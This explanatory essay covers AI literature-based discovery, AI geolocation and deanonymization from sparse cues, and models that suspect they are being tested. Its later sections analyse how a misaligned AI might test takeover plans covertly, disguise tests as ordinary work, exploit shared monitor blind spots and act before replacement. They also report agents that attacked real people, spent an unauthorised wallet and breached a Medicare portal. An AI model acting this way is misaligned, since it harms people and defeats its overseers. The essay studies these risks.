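Swanson avoided this problem by reading the papers and judging which chains made biological sense. Programs have gradually taken over parts of that judgement. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials. The program assigned each word 200 numbers, with similar numbers for words that appeared in similar contexts. The researchers then looked for materials whose numbers resembled those of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. In a backtest, the program's top 50 unstudied candidates were on average eight times as likely as others to be studied as thermoelectrics within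 five years. This shows that the program could help predict which materials researchers would study, but not that it could predict which would work.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Language models can follow and criticise an argument as well as compare words. Google's AI co-scientist, first described in 2025, uses several agents built on its Gemini models to propose hypotheses, debate them and improve the best ones. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it was opening the system to individual researchers.

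Its best-known test concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build heads but not tails. Yet nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in very different species. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out why through years of experiments. The heads pick up tails from different phages, and the tail determines which species the cf-PICI can enter.

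*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Google's AI system on a question about gene transfer that Penadés's team had answered but not yet published. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was the same as the team's. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

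Google's AI co-scientist started closer to the answer than many headlines implied. New Scientist reported that the material it received included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which already showed that these elements steal phage tails. The researchers then thought the tails had to come from phages infecting the same cell, and only later found that the elements' heads could also pick up tails outside the cell. A commenter under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) called the story a "lie" for this reason. Penadés described it more fairly: "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

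The system took a short last step, perhaps partly because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. Comparing its two days with their decade is misleading, since in that decade the researchers also produced the papers it read and ran the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they also deliberately set a question they had already explored, so the system did not have to find out which gap in the literature was worth filling.

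In other tests, the system made its suggestions before researchers ran the experiments. It proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. It also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. However, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the fibrosis drugs were already well known to counter scarring, so this result may have added little new knowledge.

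### Robin and an eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, reported in 2025 on a similar system called Robin. According to Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?*, developers at FutureHouse and Google hope to find new uses for approved drugs, among other things.

Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The literature already described how a layer of cells behind the retina clears debris from the light-sensing cells, and how this process falters in the disease. Robin proposed boosting this process and listed drugs to try. Human scientists tested the first batch on cultured cells, and Robin analysed their measurements. One compound that worked was a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme involved in the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested related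 drugs, and ripasudil worked best. Doctors in Japan have used it in eye drops for glaucoma since 2014.

FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. Other researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, so proposing one for the dry form was a fairly small step. Robin's result also depended on new observations, because it chose ripasudil only after it had results from the first drugs. The experiments showed that the drug makes cultured cells take up more debris, but not that it preserves sight, and drugs that work in a dish often fail in patients.

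### Lost solutions in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers in which people had solved them long before. Weil withdrew the claim.

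The search was still useful because Bloom had not known about those papers. Some used different terms from Erdős or never mentioned him, which makes them hard to find with keywords. The papers already contained the complete answers. The model only found them, and mathematicians confirmed them by reading the proofs.

Sometimes the answer was in two pieces. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 proved problem 281, and a reader of Bloom's site then noticed that two older theorems already implied the result. Erdős himself had proved one of them with Harold Davenport in 1936, more than 40 years before he posed the problem. This is Swanson's pattern without its main weakness. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and nobody needs to run a trial. (Models have since gone well beyond searching, as OpenAI's 377 results of October 2026 show.)

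### The enzyme in the DNA databases

Databases can contain overlooked discoveries too. One example is CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists had known since the 1980s that many bacteria have odd repeating sequences in their DNA, with short stretches of other DNA between them. In 2005 three groups compared those stretches with databases of known sequences and found that many matched viruses, which suggested that bacteria were keeping a record of past infections. Two years later, scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed the function with an experiment. They exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their own and become resistant.

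In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October, so the research was at roughly the same stage as CRISPR research before 2005.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports that Anthropic says it did not train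 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

Both accounts may be true. Two groups searching similar data can find the same thing independently, and a few hints from an expert about where to look can greatly shorten a search without anyone copying an answer. A full record of the instructions the agents received would help show how much of the discovery was theirs. Biologists will probably still have to test the enzymes to learn what they do.

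### How much is left to find

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much undiscovered knowledge the existing record contains. Swanson counted more than 300 million possible pairs of a disease and a substance, few of which have been the subject of a paper. In a small pilot study, he searched for 846 pairs, most made from randomly chosen terms, and found nothing for 789. Nine of the others led to 14 papers that hardly anyone had cited, but Swanson did not check whether their findings were right.

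*Literature Mining for the Discovery of Hidden Connections* examined hidden links between drugs, genes and diseases that researchers later reported directly. On average, the direct report came 6.5 years after the papers from which a program could have inferred the link. This suggests how much time a perfect reader might save on such discoveries, but the average leaves out links that nobody has noticed yet.

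In a study published in 2024 of how well earlier knowledge predicts new results, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models pairs of abstracts, one genuine and one with its results altered. The models picked the genuine one 81 percent of the time and the scientists 63 percent. Choosing between two equally likely results takes one bit of information, and these scores correspond to about 0.3 bits for the models and 0.05 for the scientists. The models had therefore extracted more from the literature than the experts had, but they still lacked most of the information needed, even though choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of one.

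Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, tested whether a system can find good questions instead of answers. The system took claims from papers on the atmospheres of distant planets, all published by the end of 2020, and looked for pairs that seemed to conflict. A human reviewer checked the 16 highest-ranked pairs and found only one real contradiction, a fivefold disagreement about wind speeds on one planet. The system eventually produced ten questions. Papers from 2021 to 2026 had answered two of them, partly answered seven, and left one open. One of the answered questions was whether a planet had as little water as a 2017 paper claimed. Reanalyses in 2025 found that it did not.

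That is an impressive result, but the backtest is weaker than it looks. Mao does not compare the questions with ones from an ordinary review article, and acknowledges that astronomers were already watching these planets closely. Language models worded the questions and judged the outcomes, and a recent model may well have been trained on papers from after 2020. Models trained only on text from before the cutoff would avoid that problem. Human editing also introduced some hindsight. One question asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed earlier predictions, but the telescope launched a year after the cutoff.

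Systems that go beyond the record must also make mistakes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider the statements that a model's training data make plausible without settling. If a fraction γ of the ones it proposes are true, it makes

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every falsehood. At 10 percent, that is one discovery for nine false claims. Further thought can raise γ only as far as the data allow, and after that someone has to test the claims.

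The published record is unreliable. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with only six. Conclusions that depend on a chain of findings are even less reliable. If each finding independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36 percent for a chain of two and 22 percent for a chain of three. A careful reader can give less weight to small or badly designed studies, but a paper often leaves out the details that would show what went wrong.

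Unpublished negative results are harder to allow for. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the published trials, 94 percent seemed to show that the drug worked. The agency's reviewers had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. A reader who knew that journals favour positive results could have guessed that the published figure was too high, but could not have worked out from the articles, without the agency's files, which of the missing trials had failed.

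## What current AI models infer from sparse cues

AI models can often identify a beach from a snapshot, or an author from a few forum comments. This looks like inference from almost nothing, so it helps to know how much information these identifications require and where it comes from.

### Thirty-three bits

Identifying one person among 8.2 billion takes log₂(8,200,000,000), or about 33, bits of information. Identifying one author among 100,000 takes about 17. If a fraction p of people share a trait, learning that someone has it gives log₂(1/p) bits. A person's sex gives one bit, a birthday without the year about 8.5, and living in a particular town of 20,000 people about 18.6. Together these three facts leave about 27 people, and the year of birth usually narrows them down to one.

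A few ordinary facts can identify most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle's 2006 estimate was 63 percent. The 2026 paper also cites a finding that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

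Bits from different cues add up only if the cues are independent. Knowing that a person speaks Portuguese provides about 5 bits and knowing that they live in Brazil provides about 5.3, but the language adds almost nothing once the country is known.

A cue is also useless to a reader who doesn't know what it is associated with. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a right turn from the left-hand lane that Melbourne is famous for. A reader who doesn't know the term learns only that the writer commutes, while one who knows it can narrow the writer's likely home from the whole world to a city of about 5 million people, a gain of nearly 11 bits of information.

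In general, a cue that points to a place supplies

log₂(P(cue | place) / P(cue))

bits in favour of that place. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, mention short roadside posts with a reflector and a black cap, which are typical of Austria and the former Yugoslavia. Suppose that such posts appear in 20 percent of road scenes in one country and 1 percent of scenes worldwide. Spotting one makes that country 20 times as likely, a gain of 4.3 bits. But someone has to learn the two percentages first, and that takes hundreds of pictures whose locations are known. A model trained on millions of pictures can pick up thousands of such percentages, including some for details that people have never thought to name. The photograph supplies the post, and the earlier pictures supply its meaning, much as people recognised Napoleon in 168 bits because they had seen him before.

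### Where a photograph comes from

In spring 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's model o3 had identified the exact Californian beach in a photograph of little more than sand, surf and a kite. Sceptics suspected that the file contained hidden location data, or that the model had stored information about where Piper lived. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule out such explanations in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He used one picture from Google Street View and old photographs of his own that were not online. He copied only the pixels into new files, which removed any hidden data, and flipped every picture left to right.

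| Picture | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right plateau, with a specific guess 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | The right place, give or take 8 km |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
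| Close-up of a brown river | Mekong, Thailand | Ganges, India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | A suburb of Minneapolis |

Two of the six answers are remarkably accurate and the other four are wrong. The model still correctly dated the student's room to between 2000 and 2007 from the laptop and the grainy image. When Alexander told it that the river photograph was from 2008, it also moved the Mekong from fourth place to first, but it then chose a spot about 1,100 km from the true location. One patch of lawn may look just like another, in which case no reasoner could work out the location from the image alone.

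The answer about Nepal carries 19.5 bits of information if the photo is equally likely to have been taken on any patch of land on Earth, because a circle with a radius of 8 km covers about one part in 740,000 of that land. But people photograph some places far more than others. Gorak Shep is the last stop on the trek to Everest Base Camp, and trekkers post pictures of the surrounding rocks every year. A holiday photo of bare, high rock is therefore far more likely to come from there than from a random patch of land, so the model needed far fewer bits from the picture itself.

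Alexander compared his first reaction to that of a chimpanzee seeing a helicopter. He later became calmer because the model seemed to use vegetation, sky and rock, which people can use too, and because it failed when the picture contained too little information.

Other informal tests from that time had mixed results. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a match at GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is. Over five rounds o3 narrowly outscored a strong player, Sam Patterson, although Patterson's guess was closer in three rounds. Patterson also planted false coordinates in some files. The model read them but disregarded them because they pointed to Bangkok and the scene looked Andean. This is good evidence that it was using the picture, but it also shows that a model will read hidden data if it can, so testers need to remove it. One reader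 quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photographs and got one exact answer, one correct country, two guesses in the wrong part of the Mediterranean and one on the wrong continent.

Piper had given o3 very long instructions, and many people credited them for its success. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke found that the instructions made no useful difference and that newer models did worse than o3. The test pictures were public, but Goedecke argues that the models would have scored better if they had memorised the pictures. That makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, though a model could have remembered a few.

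### Champions and benchmarks

Larger tests better show how often models succeed. Talreja and colleagues asked models to name the country shown in 500 GeoGuessr scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.2 percent right and GPT-5 88.4 percent, while three champion players scored 97.3, 96.7 and 90 percent. Small open-weight models scored between 58 and 69 percent. Random guessing among a hundred countries would be right about 1 percent of the time.

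The players also wrote down the evidence for their answers, and the researchers measured how closely other explanations of the same scenes matched theirs. On a scale where a paraphrase scored 98, two human experts typically scored 57 against each other and the best AI model scored 44. A language model that was told the location but never saw the picture scored 18, and some small models that did see it scored barely higher. Talreja and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer first and then produce a justification, sometimes with details that are not in the picture. o3's explanation that it based its answer about the beach on the colour and grain of the sand is therefore weak evidence of what it used.

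Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let 23 models turn and move around inside Street View scenes without internet access. Forty-two of the scenes came from the 2023 and 2024 finals of the GeoGuessr World Cup. A guess that misses by d kilometres earns

5,000 × e^(−10d/14,917)

points, so a random point on the globe would earn about 130 on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, as if it had missed by 207 km every time. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. The comparison is rough, because the players had only a minute but could use a map.

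Those finals had aired publicly, so the models might have learned the answers. To check, Mao and colleagues tested them on 80 further locations that the researchers chose themselves. Nineteen of the 23 models did better on these than on the finals, and the ranking hardly changed, so there is no sign that the models had memorised the broadcasts. The models may still have seen other pictures of the same roads. As another precaution, *Not Where You Think* (2026) removes pictures that resemble landmarks from its set of 525 ordinary photographs. This prevents models from relying on landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower, but they can still use what they have learned about things like French road signs.

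Across all the models, 46 percent of attempts at the finals scored zero, mostly because the model never gave an answer. GPT-5.2 scored badly overall, but it averaged 4,324 points on the newly chosen locations where it answered, which may have been the easier ones.

On the same benchmark, models were much better at applying old observations to a scene than at making new ones. The four models best at giving coordinates averaged about three moves or fewer per scene, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98 percent of its score when the researchers hid half of every view. In another set of tasks, a model had to find something nearby that was out of sight at the start, such as the name on a shop. General knowledge was little help there, and no model got more than 35 percent of these tasks right.

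### Traits and authors

AI models can infer facts about people from their remarks, just as they can infer locations from road signs. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income, occupation, place of residence and sex. GPT-4's first answer was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three was right 95 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time for sex, but almost never for a home town.

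The researchers took the correct answers from people who had read the same users' comments and could look things up. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers about traits that such readers could work out. We can learn little from it about users whose comments reveal nothing, or about cues that people cannot see. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model did the work at about a hundredth of the price of the human readers and 240 times as fast. Lermen and colleagues report that a later system, AutoProfiler, extracted such traits with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. They agree that models mostly use signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and do so far more cheaply.

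Programs could recognise some authors by style before large language models existed. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested a program on blog posts by 100,000 authors. It identified the right author about 20 percent of the time, whereas random guessing would succeed once in 100,000 tries. But a program can only recognise someone if it has other writing by that person. A model trained on hundreds of a columnist's articles may identify the columnist from a paragraph, but it cannot identify a diarist who never published anything.

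### Linking anonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. One test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had models look for the right account among about 89,000, with the option to decline to answer. At the setting where 99 percent of the proposed matches were correct, the models identified 45 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

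Another, much harder test used only what 9,781 Reddit users had said about films. When 99 percent of their matches had to be correct, the models found only 2.8 percent of the users. People who had written more were much easier to find. With the requirement relaxed to 90 percent, the models found 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is expected, since each film adds a few bits of information and picking one person out of 9,781 takes about 13 bits.

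In a more realistic test, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 33 scientists from published interviews that left out their names. It probably identified nine, gave the wrong name for two and gave no answer for 22. The researchers could check the names only by hand.

People who link their own accounts are probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous, so the success rates may be too high. The models may also have seen the forum posts in training. Lermen and colleagues point out that letting the model reason for longer raised the share of LinkedIn users found from 36 to 45 percent, which memory alone would not easily explain. But a model that reasons for longer may also recall more of what it saw in training.

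### When a 99 percent match is usually wrong

Each of the 987 people in the LinkedIn test had an account among the 89,000. An investigator with an anonymous letter usually can't be sure that its author is among the candidates, so a match that seems nearly certain can be almost worthless as evidence.

Suppose a test recognises the true author of a letter 99 percent of the time and wrongly accepts 1 percent of everyone else. If an investigator runs it on a million candidates, one of whom wrote the letter, it will probably accept the author, but it will also accept about 10,000 other people. Each person it accepts has about a 1 in 10,100 chance of being the author.

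Counting in bits makes the mistake easy to see, because a positive result multiplies the odds by 99, or 6.6 bits, while finding one person in a million takes about 20 bits. Positive results on three independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance that the flagged person is the right one to about 49 percent, and a fourth would raise it to 99 percent. If all four tests rely on the same turn of phrase, they are not independent, and an innocent person flagged by one will usually be flagged by the others.

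Lermen and colleagues allow for this problem with the formula

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F),

where π is the share of searches in which a true match exists. T is how often the system then finds it, M is how often it picks the wrong person instead, and F is how often it proposes somebody when there is no match at all. They estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 has a true match, their system could find 9 percent of the matches while being right 90 percent of the time.

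The data are too limited to support that estimate. It requires F to be no more than about one in a million, but the researchers measured F on only 5,000 searches with no true match. Even if the system proposed nobody in any of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, only about 1.5 percent of its matches would be right. It would take far more searches to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

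### Traits in medical images

Medical images provide the best evidence that models can use cues people cannot see. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Its estimates of new patients' ages were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with about 7 years for guessing the average age every time. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it could tell which was which 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Eye doctors had not known that a patient's sex could be determined from a retinal photograph.

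Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. On the same kind of paired comparison, the networks scored between 91 and 99 percent, and they still did well on heavily blurred images. Radiologists do not know how to do this. Body mass and disease predicted race far less well, so neither explains the result.

The networks learned to tell a patient's sex from photographs of the eye by training on many thousands of labelled examples. No theory of the eye had predicted that the sexes would differ there, and an untrained network of the same design would have done no better than chance. The photographs had always contained this information, but doctors had never extracted it.

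Hidden cues in X-rays can also mislead researchers about what a network has inferred. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. In one of those systems 34 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in another about 1 percent, so a network could appear to diagnose pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. William Lotter reported in 2024 that the way technicians take and process X-rays also influences what networks predict about race, so some of that signal may come from the equipment and its settings rather than the patient's body.

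### Models that suspect a test

Models also draw conclusions about their own situation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech.

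Every run was a test, so the 96 percent figure measures how often the model suspected a test when it was in one, not its overall accuracy. A model that always suspected a test would have scored 100 percent without noticing anything. The value of the suspicion as evidence depends on how often the model also has it during ordinary work. If that rate were 48 percent, the suspicion would provide one bit of evidence that the model was being tested, and if it were 96 percent, the suspicion would provide none.

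*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used. Investigators examined a model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

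A model may recognize a test from ordinary cues, such as an invented company or a conveniently placed password. These are common in tests, and published descriptions of AI evaluations contain many examples a model could learn from.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI exercise in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. However, it also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, so its mistake about the facts was not the whole problem.

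## Whether gaps in knowledge would make a misaligned AI's early plans fail visibly

Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it was wrong about who was real. Some writers find this kind of mistake reassuring, because if a *misaligned* AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) tried to take power while still ignorant of important facts, it might fail in public and give people time to act. Writers on AI risk call a visible, survivable failure of a dangerous system a *warning shot*.

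### The hopeful argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An early misaligned AI would lack facts that its plans depend on.
2. Because of these gaps, its plans would fail.
3. People would notice the failure and understand what caused it.
4. They would respond well enough to prevent a later, more capable attempt.

*Limits to Learning* argues that for a task as new as taking over the world, "the required data must be collected, by trying and conspicuously ...". It compares this with the Moon landings, which depended on exhaustive simulator training and on engineers who were free to fail with rockets until they knew enough. But the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded. The failures had come earlier, in tests of the parts. The comparison therefore suggests that an AI would need to test its plans, but not that it would have to fail at the whole task first. It doesn't show whether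 anyone would notice the tests.

According to the essay, people could still be in danger. Its greater concern is large groups of AIs that run part of the economy and gain power slowly as people come to depend on them. In that case, there might be no failed plan to see.

The blogger titotal, who disputed the claim about the falling apple, comes closest to holding all four premises. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that many of the variables in a takeover "simply cannot be known without massive experimentation (which risks exposure)". The title refers to a player in a staged video-game clip who charges in before the team is ready. On this view, the first AI to attack will be the most overconfident one, and a series of failed attacks would build support for drastic safety measures.

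Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, accepts much less of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend) right on the first "critical" try. But he denies that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". His claim is about what people can learn, and it would hold even if the AI knew everything it needed. He also thinks there may be no clear alarm, that a takeover could be abrupt, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone agreed about the danger.

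### A plan with ten steps

Gaps in knowledge harm long plans most. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all work, and the AI's ignorance leaves each step with a 90 percent chance of working. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of working is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Now suppose the AI can test each of the ten steps beforehand, and that testing raises each step's chance of working to 99 percent, so the whole plan works 90 percent of the time. If people have a 5 percent chance of noticing each test, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. If being noticed ends the plan, an AI that tests first succeeds 0.60 × 0.90, or 54 percent, of the time, compared with 35 percent without testing. Testing lowers the chance of success only when people have more than about a 9 percent chance of noticing each test.

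These figures change a lot if the errors are not independent. Suppose all ten steps depend on one assumption, which has a 90 percent chance of being right, and every step works if it is. The whole plan then has the same 90 percent chance of working as each step, and the AI needs only one test instead of ten. The people watching can make correlated errors too. If they rely on one monitoring program that recognises either all tests of this kind or none, and there is a 5 percent chance that it recognises them, ten tests are no riskier than one.

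Other shared errors would hurt the AI. If a simulation is built on a false assumption, every step that depends on that assumption will pass its tests, just as millions of practice games played under a mistyped rule of chess would never reveal the mistake. If there is a one-in-five chance that the tests mislead the AI in this way and leave each step with a 90 percent chance of working, the tested plan's chance of success falls from 90 percent to 79 percent, even if nobody notices the tests.

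An AI could also run tests that look like ordinary work. The research or business tasks that people give it involve many observations, and some of these could also be useful for a plan of its own. People might watch every test without suspecting anything. If they have a 0.5 percent chance of recognising the purpose of each test, ten tests would give the plan away about 5 percent of the time. But ordinary work reveals little about some contingent facts, such as how governments and companies would react to an open attempt to take power.

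The AI could also pick a plan that needs less knowledge. A plan with three steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success works 73 percent of the time. If the AI can make a second, independent try at each step, the chance of success per step rises to 99 percent, and even a ten-step plan works 90 percent of the time with no testing beforehand. This requires that a failed step goes unnoticed or passes for an accident. The AI can also cope with chaos if it can correct the plan along the way, and AI Impacts concedes that many people's worries do not depend on intricate chains of events.

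All these strategies depend on the AI knowing which of its beliefs are doubtful, and current models often don't. In Zhang's invented worlds, models that had made a physics error usually checked their work and reported no errors. In other tests, models were poor at picking the most informative experiment. An AI with those faults might put its chances of success at 90 percent when they were 35 percent. This is good evidence for the hopeful argument about systems like today's, but an AI that could seriously threaten humanity would probably be better at judging its own knowledge.

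### Acting early or waiting

An AI that knows its plan is weak may wait. titotal replies that the AI cannot wait forever, because people might shut it down or discover its plans, or a rival AI might act first.

titotal estimates when the first attack would come by imagining 1,000 AIs that are all secretly planning to take over. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, say 80 percent, but has to estimate how long it needs. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. Most of the AIs are roughly right, yet the first attack typically comes after only 3.8 years, because the AI with the lowest estimate moves first. With ten AIs, it typically comes after 7.5 years. With three, there is a one in eight chance that all of them wait the full ten years.

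In another version, developers release better and better AIs over five years. The preparation the AIs need falls from ten years to one, and their estimates become more accurate. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years, 7.6 years too early.

titotal presents these models as illustrations, and they rest on an assumption that may well be false, which is that the AIs make independent mistakes. Many AIs could be copies of one model or could have learned from nearly the same text. If shared errors accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the estimates, the first of 1,000 attacks would come after about eight years on average instead of about three and a half. The models also measure how early an attack is, not how likely it is to fail.

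titotal found one case in which the AIs win. If the preparation needed starts at 100 years and falls to one over half a century, even the overconfident early AIs are still preparing when much better ones appear. With 70 years at the start, the first attack is premature again.

An AI's choice between acting and waiting also depends on what it expects to happen to it. Suppose it would have a 5 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance next year. If it has a probability s of still running next year with the same goals, waiting gives it a chance of

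s × 50 percent,

which is better than acting now only if s is more than 10 percent. An AI that is 95 percent sure its makers will replace or correct it has a 2.5 percent chance if it waits, so it does better to act at once, even though it will fail 19 times in 20. As titotal points out, less capable AIs may be the most desperate, because they know that replacements are coming. One failed attack might also set off others, from AIs that expect a crackdown.

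This reasoning leaves out the option of never attacking. If an AI values a future under human control even a tenth as much as one it controls, cooperating is better than an attack with a 5 percent chance of success. An AI that expects its successor to share its goals also loses little by being replaced. The AIs most likely to attack early are therefore those that expect to lose nearly everything by cooperating. titotal mentions an AI that values success so highly that it would accept odds of a million to one, but does not expect many AIs to be like that.

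### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI capable of taking over would not reveal itself by failing. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, an AI that could kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment, and people have essentially lost once such an opponent exists. They also do not expect warnings to grow in proportion to the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet.

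By definition, an AI that can reliably defeat humanity will not fail when it tries. The question is whether some AI would try before it reached that level. titotal concedes that an extremely rapid rise in ability would leave no time for such an attempt, but considers that kind of rise very unlikely. Christiano also expects a more gradual rise. Developers train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities, so weaker versions of a dangerous ability should appear first. These would reveal what the AI can do, but not necessarily what it intends.

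Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a weaker AI might cause a disaster that people survive, so they disagree with titotal mostly about whether people would draw the right conclusion from it.

The AI also faces a first critical try, because its makers may delete it if an open attack fails. But humanity may face many AIs, and only one has to succeed. If ten unprepared AIs attack one after another, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. A series of failed attacks is reassuring only if people react strongly to the first few.

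### The incidents of 2026

Recent accidents give some evidence that people can take months to notice when an AI misbehaves. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI learned in September of a case from June 26, in which a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task. The model's written reasoning shows that it questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

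Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to show where the delays arose in another case. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian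 prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

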